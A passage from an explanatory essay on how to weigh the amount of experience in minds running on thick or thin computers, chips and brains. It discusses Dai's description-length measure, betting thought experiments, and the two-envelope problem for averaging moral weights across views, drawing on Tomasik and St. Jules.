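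He compares this to valuing companies or art. Someone who cared about companies for their own sake might say that General Electric is more of a company than a two-person start-up. Someone who cared about art probably wouldn't say that cutting a large painting into four pieces makes four times as much art. A collector could count canvases or square metres without being wrong about the painting.

People can disagree about such weights even when they agree about how minds work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), Tomasik and the research analyst Luke Muehlhauser agreed that consciousness is physical and has no sharp boundary. But Tomasik gave an electron a tiny amount of moral weight, while Muehlhauser gave it none, just as he wouldn't call an electron furniture to a tiny degree. Because the universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons, even a tiny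 weight for each could matter a great deal. According to the notes, there may be no experiment that could settle such a dispute, though both men could learn many more facts and see how their intuitions changed.

Dai suggested a similar reading of the description-length measure, in which the weights express how much we care. The measure gives a computer two atoms thick twice the weight of one that is one atom thick. Suppose you are running on the thick computer and must either move to the thin one or let a coin flip decide whether someone shuts you down. Both options halve your expected weight, so if only that weight matters, you should be indifferent. Dai found this counterintuitive. Weights that express how much we care can also depend on things other than simplicity, so we can prefer the thin computer to the coin flip.

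Dai wavered between the two readings. Elsewhere he proposed that description length sets only an upper limit on how much we can value a mind. The thick computer could then matter up to twice as much as the thin one, but it wouldn't have to. This avoids the odd result, but leaves people to choose any value below the limit.

### Bets on thick transistors

The LessWrong post *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* uses bets to argue that thickness adds no experience. Its thick computer is two thin ones stuck together, the reverse of yttrium's sawing. Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin to decide whether to run a person on one thin computer or on two, and each copy can bet that there are two. If there are two computers, both copies win, so each should bet as if the probability of two were 2/3.

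Now suppose the coin determines whether there is one thin computer or one double-thick computer. The experimenter takes one bet either way, so the right probability for betting on the thick computer is 1/2. If each layer counted as a separate computer, that probability would be 2/3, or 1,000/1,001 if the thick computer were a thousand times as thick as the thin one.

The post also describes knocking on a box to ask how many Chinese dishes to order. Two people inside would want two dishes, but the thick computer runs the same program as the thin one and orders the same number. An engineer could make the computer measure its own thickness and give its desires more weight when it is thick. But the engineer could just as easily make it give them more weight at high tide, and nobody would conclude that tides produce experience.

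However, the right probability for betting depends on how many bets the experimenter accepts. If two separate thin computers share one loudspeaker and the experimenter accepts only one bet through it, that probability falls to 1/2, although both computers are still running. The post warns that betting is not always a reliable guide to probability, and it seems an even less reliable guide to experience. So the argument gives thickness no special role in a machine's choices, but someone who believes that thick machines contain more experience would expect the same bets and the same dinner order.

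A realist's main objection to treating the amount of experience as a choice is that a being's pain shouldn't depend on what observers choose to count. If a datacentre's owners decided to ignore machines with narrow wires, nobody running on those machines would hurt any less. Tomasik could agree, because the decision would change only how the owners treat the machines, and he could also call it cruel.

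The objection is strongest against choosing whether a machine suffers and how intense its suffering feels. It is weaker for fractional amounts of experience, which the sufferer can't detect. But it would be deeply wrong to decide that two people with identical toothaches count as one, so whole-number differences, at least, don't seem to be just a matter of choice.

### An average that depends on the unit

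Suppose you give equal probability to the energy view and to the view that only independent runs count. The chip machine uses 50 times as much power as the brain, so one second of its toothache counts as much as 50 seconds of the brain's on the energy view, and as much as one second if we count runs. If you average the two values, the result depends on whether the unit is a second of the brain's toothache or a second of the machine's.

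| | Energy | Independent runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chip machine, in brains | 50 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Value of the brain, in chip machines | 0.02 | 1 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the machine is worth 25.5 brains. In the second, the brain is worth 0.51 machines, so the machine is worth 1/0.51, or about 1.96 brains. Suppose you can cure the toothache of one chip machine or the equally intense toothaches of ten people. The first calculation favours curing the machine, and the second favours curing the people.

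The arithmetic is correct in both rows. The trouble is that the two views share no common unit. The energy view gives the ratio between the machine and the brain, but it doesn't tell us whether a brain matters as much if that view is true as it does if the runs view is true. Let c be the value of a brain on the energy view divided by its value on the runs view. The machine's average value in brains is then

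(50c + 1) / (c + 1)

Using the brain as the unit sets c to 1 and gives 25.5, while using the machine sets c to 1/50 and gives 1.96. Other values of c can produce any answer between 1 and 50. For example, setting c to 0.225 makes the machine worth ten brains. The welfare-per-joule table gives the brain 0.05 in every row, so averaging its columns implicitly sets c to 1.

### Two envelopes and two elephants

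This resembles an old puzzle in which you hold one of two envelopes and know only that one contains twice as much money as the other. Call the amount in yours x. The other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is treating x as the same amount in both cases. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, x is £10 when swapping gains money and £20 when it loses money, so you are equally likely to gain or lose £10.

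Tomasik describes the moral version on Reducing Suffering, crediting Carl Shulman with the comparison to envelopes. In Tomasik's example, two elephants and a human are about to suffer, and you can help either the elephants or the human. He uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. If you give equal probability to weighting by neurons and to counting every animal equally, the two elephants are worth 1.25 humans on average. But if you measure in pairs of elephants instead, the human is worth 1.25 pairs on average.

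Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution when the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose you care only about how many neurons fire in certain pleasure regions. You have measured this as 1 for a human, and two elephants together have a value of either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The elephants' expected value is 1.25, so they count for more than the human. Changing the unit can't reverse this, because the human's value is already known.

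Two different sets of values have no such fixed point. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 changes none of the choices that follow from that view alone. But if the numbers from the view that weights by neurons are multiplied by 1,000, the averages become 500.5 for the human and 251 for the two elephants, so the human wins.

If the amount of experience is a degree of care, the energy view and the runs view are also different sets of values, and c has no correct value. You could decide to care about both energy and runs at a fixed exchange rate, which would remove the problem unless you were unsure about the rate. If the amount is a fact, c may have a correct value, but nobody knows it. Discovering that the energy view is true could mean that chips contain more experience than we thought, or that brains contain less.

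### Fixing the human case

Michael St. Jules (2024) argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* that human welfare should be the unit. We know how bad our own suffering is because we experience it, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make our suffering matter less. He compares this to discovering that ice is water, which means the world contains more water than people thought, without reducing the amount in the lakes. If we apply this reasoning to the two measures, c is 1 and the chip machine is worth 25.5 brains.

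St. Jules accepts that aliens with a slightly different kind of suffering could use their own suffering as the unit. Humans and aliens could then agree on all the probabilities, yet each would give the other more weight than the other gave itself. He thinks this is no worse than other disagreements about what matters.

Humans don't have a single unit either. The same problem arises within one person if a certain pain might matter either twice or half as much as a certain frustrated preference. St. Jules would then do the calculation separately for each unit and choose between the results by another method, such as bargaining.

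A more serious difficulty is that you can feel how intense your toothache is, but not how much of it there is. A person on the chip machine has exactly the same evidence about their toothache as you have about yours. In Leuenberger's room with the red and blue doors, neither you nor your double knows who is the original. If each of you takes your own toothache as the unit, the original should value the chip machine at 25.5 brains and the emulation at 1.96, so neither of you can tell which figure to use.

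### Bargaining and limiting large numbers

Another way to make views comparable is to set the worst available outcome on each to 0 and the best to 1. In the case of the two elephants and the human, this makes helping the elephants and helping the human equally good. Tomasik rejects this as a general rule because it can favour selfishness. If you are unsure whether only your own welfare matters or that of all animals does, you can probably move much further up the first view's scale by improving your own life than up the second view's scale by helping animals.

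Under this rule, how many brains a machine is worth also depends on who else is suffering. If only one brain and one chip machine have toothache, curing the machine achieves 50/51 of the possible good on the energy view and half of it on the runs view, which makes the machine worth about 2.8 brains. If nine more people have toothache, the same machine is worth about 8.6 brains.

Tomasik prefers to divide resources between the views by bargaining, as factions in a parliament might. Suppose you have £1,000, and curing a chip machine costs £10 while curing a person costs £1. If half the money is spent according to each view, the energy view's share cures 50 machines and the runs view's share cures 500 people, without anyone having to choose a value for c. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Tomasik also uses this method to keep possible suffering in fundamental physics from dominating his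 other concerns.

Bargaining still requires someone to decide how many seats each view gets. It is also harder to use for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to ban painful programs on chips. The factions could trade votes across decisions or hold a lottery, but different bargaining rules can then produce different results.

Some people would refuse to let the largest number dominate. Suppose you give a probability of one in a billion to measuring experience by mass and clock time, and the rest to counting runs. The Lego machine's toothache is then worth about 3 × 10¹⁶ atomic toothaches if the atomic machine is the unit, but the two are worth almost exactly the same if the Lego machine is the unit. St. Jules discusses a similar problem with conscious subsystems in brains. He thinks it would be fanatical to set priorities by the tiny probability that the number of subsystems rises so steeply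 with brain size that one whale could outweigh all living humans.

You could ignore every view with a probability below, say, 1%, but which views you ignored would depend on how you divided them. If you gave the matter view a probability of 1.5%, you would consider it. But if you split it equally into views about total mass, moving electrons and volume, each would have 0.5%, and you would ignore all three.

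You could also use the geometric mean, which multiplies the two values and takes the square root. This makes the chip machine worth √(50 × 1), or about 7.1 brains, whichever unit you use. But together, the chip machine and a brain would be worth √(51 × 2), or about 10.1 brains, so adding one brain would add about three brains' worth of experience. And if you gave any probability to a view on which chips contain no experience, the chip machine's value would be zero.
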